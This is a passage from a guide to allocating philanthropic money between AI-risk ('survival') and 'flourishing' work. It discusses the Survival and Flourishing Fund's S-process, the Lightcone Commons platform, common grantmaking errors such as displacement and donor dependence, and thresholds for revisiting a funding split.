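In practice, a funder largely determines its split when it chooses its assessors. The family foundation in the middle case could give a $33 million budget to one assessor with good judgement about flourishing and divide the rest among people who know survival work.

### How well the process works under pressure

A round takes six to eight months, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that is a long time in AI. Speculation grants are faster, usually reaching applicants within a month of approval, but they can be larger than the assessors would have chosen. In 2023, for example, the programme that became MATS received an early grant of $885,000, but the S-process and a parallel process called Lightspeed Grants later recommended about $346,000 between them.

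Assessors are also short of time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications and that the fund expected each assessor to spend about 30 hours, which is about nine minutes per application if none of that time goes to meetings. Mowshowitz felt rushed even though he spent more than 30 hours and was already familiar with many of the applicants. Another assessor from that round, writing in *SFF is very suboptimal*, called the experience bad for both applicants and assessors, but thought the grants were probably worth more than half of what a better system could have done with the same money. If that is right, a better system might add as much value as a large new donor.

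Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and helped develop the S-process software, started a second version in 2026. He planned a round every three months, beginning with about $20 million (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Assessors can skip applications outside their expertise, and nobody has to attend meetings. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year can join as a funder. Assessors earn 2 percent of the money they direct and the platform takes 3 percent, so the employee would pay about $50,000 in fees on $1 million of grants.

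When several funders want the same grant, they split it in proportion to their budgets. If one would fund a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone. An employee with $1 million who wanted the same $110,000 project as a funder with $10 million would pay $10,000 of it. A large funder saves much less. If the family foundation had $30 million in a round where the others had $20 million in total, it would pay 60 percent of any grant that everybody wanted.

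Habryka estimates that a funder needs two or three hours if it brings an assessor it already trusts, about ten to choose among assessors it doesn't know, and about 50 to pick grants itself. For the employee, the ten-hour option is probably the best of the three. Mowshowitz hopes the platform will stop new donors from giving only to safe and familiar recipients, missing small or strange projects, or holding the money for years. Mowshowitz has a financial interest as one of the platform's paid assessors, but these are real dangers for busy people whose expertise lies elsewhere.

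### Common errors and how to notice them

The easiest mistake is to trust a grant's label. A commenter doubted that Longview's Digital Sentience Fund would improve the long-term future. The fund's manager replied that this was the main goal, provided humans avoid an AI takeover, though only through work on the wellbeing of AI systems. They disagreed about whether general research on AI consciousness serves that goal. The manager counted broad research and field-building among the best ways to achieve it, while the commenter feared that field-building would mostly attract people interested in the welfare of present-day models. A funder has probably made this mistake if it labels a grant "flourishing" in its spreadsheet and nobody on the staff can explain how the grant would change F.

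Funders often judge a grant by an organisation's average return because past successes are easier to see than the effect of more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reran its 2025 curves to find out what assessors would have done with another $5 million. The AI Futures Project had received $2.0 million, the most of any applicant, but would have got only $20,000 more. FAR AI, a safety research group, had received $919,000 and would have got another $250,000, while Forethought had received $103,000 and would have got another $80,000. A grant proposal that lists an organisation's achievements but doesn't say what it would do with extra money gives funders little evidence of what that money would achieve.

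A grant can displace other donors' money, immediately or soon afterwards, so that the grantee's budget rises by less than the grant. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund guarded against this by waiting for Lightspeed Grants to set its amounts first, since many groups had applied to both. A grant can also lead other donors to give more. Many of the groups Coefficient Giving rates most highly want only a minority of their money from any one donor, so an outside dollar can allow Good Ventures to give about one dollar more. Before making a large grant, a funder should ask the other main donors what they would do with and without it.

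Funders can easily mistake pledges for spending. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2025 total of $34.9 million, recipients had received only $6.7 million of it. If a funder's estimate of what others spend matches the announced totals but not what grantees have received, the estimate is probably too high, and the funder may give too little to a field that looks well funded.

Finally, a generous funder can make grantees dependent on it. In the middle case, the family foundation would provide 36 percent of all the money for flourishing work, and in the high case 62 percent. If it then withdrew, much of the field would close. The clearest sign of dependence is a grantee that gets more than half its budget from one donor and has no plan for losing that donor. A grantee with several donors can still be at risk if their wealth depends on the same AI companies. To reduce the risk,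 a funder can offer matching pledges, announce any exit at least a year ahead, and pay for the grantee to raise money elsewhere.

### When to reopen the split

A funder should redo the five steps once a year, and sooner if there is a large change. It should write down in advance what counts as large, so that it doesn't react to every headline or explain away bad news. The thresholds below are illustrative.

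| Event | Threshold | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A large funder arrives or leaves | Others' payments to either aim change by a quarter | The target split |
| Marginal applications get worse | In a blind comparison, assessors usually prefer last year's weakest funded proposals to this year's | The cap for that aim |
| AI forecasts change | The median date in a chosen forecast moves a third closer or further away | The spending rate and both caps |
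| The risk of catastrophe changes | The funder's own estimate halves or doubles | The elasticity of S |
| AI shares fall or rise | The monthly average price moves by 30 percent | The funder's budget and the estimate of others' spending |

A new funder matters most in flourishing work, because that field is so small. In the middle case, the employee should switch to survival once others' spending on flourishing passes $90 million. If one newcomer added $35 million, the family foundation's gift to flourishing would drop from $33 million to nothing. New money for survival has the opposite effect, but far more of it is needed. Other funders would have to add $700 million to survival work to raise the foundation's gift to flourishing to $67 million.

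Beliefs about risk can matter as much as money. If the family foundation lowered its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10 because of new safeguards, a would fall from 0.02 to about 0.009, and under the formula its whole $100 million would move to flourishing.

For AI forecasts, a single benchmark is a poor trigger for a budget review because models can become too capable for it to measure. In early 2026, Berger noted that METR was struggling to keep measuring how long a task AI systems could complete, because the systems could already do so many of its test tasks. Berger had also begun several years in a row half expecting AI progress to slow down, but it continued. Checking a forecasting site's predicted date every quarter would have prompted a review sooner than waiting for a slowdown.

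Budgets based on share prices need to use a monthly average, because Anthropic's share price rose by nearly two-thirds in eight days in late 2026. If prices fall, the employee can grant less next year, while the family foundation may need to replace money that other donors can no longer give, starting with good organisations that would otherwise lose their staff.

When a trigger is met, the funder should normally change only its new grants. If it cuts grants it has already promised, organisations will learn not to rely on its promises when hiring, and both fields will be able to use less money the following year.
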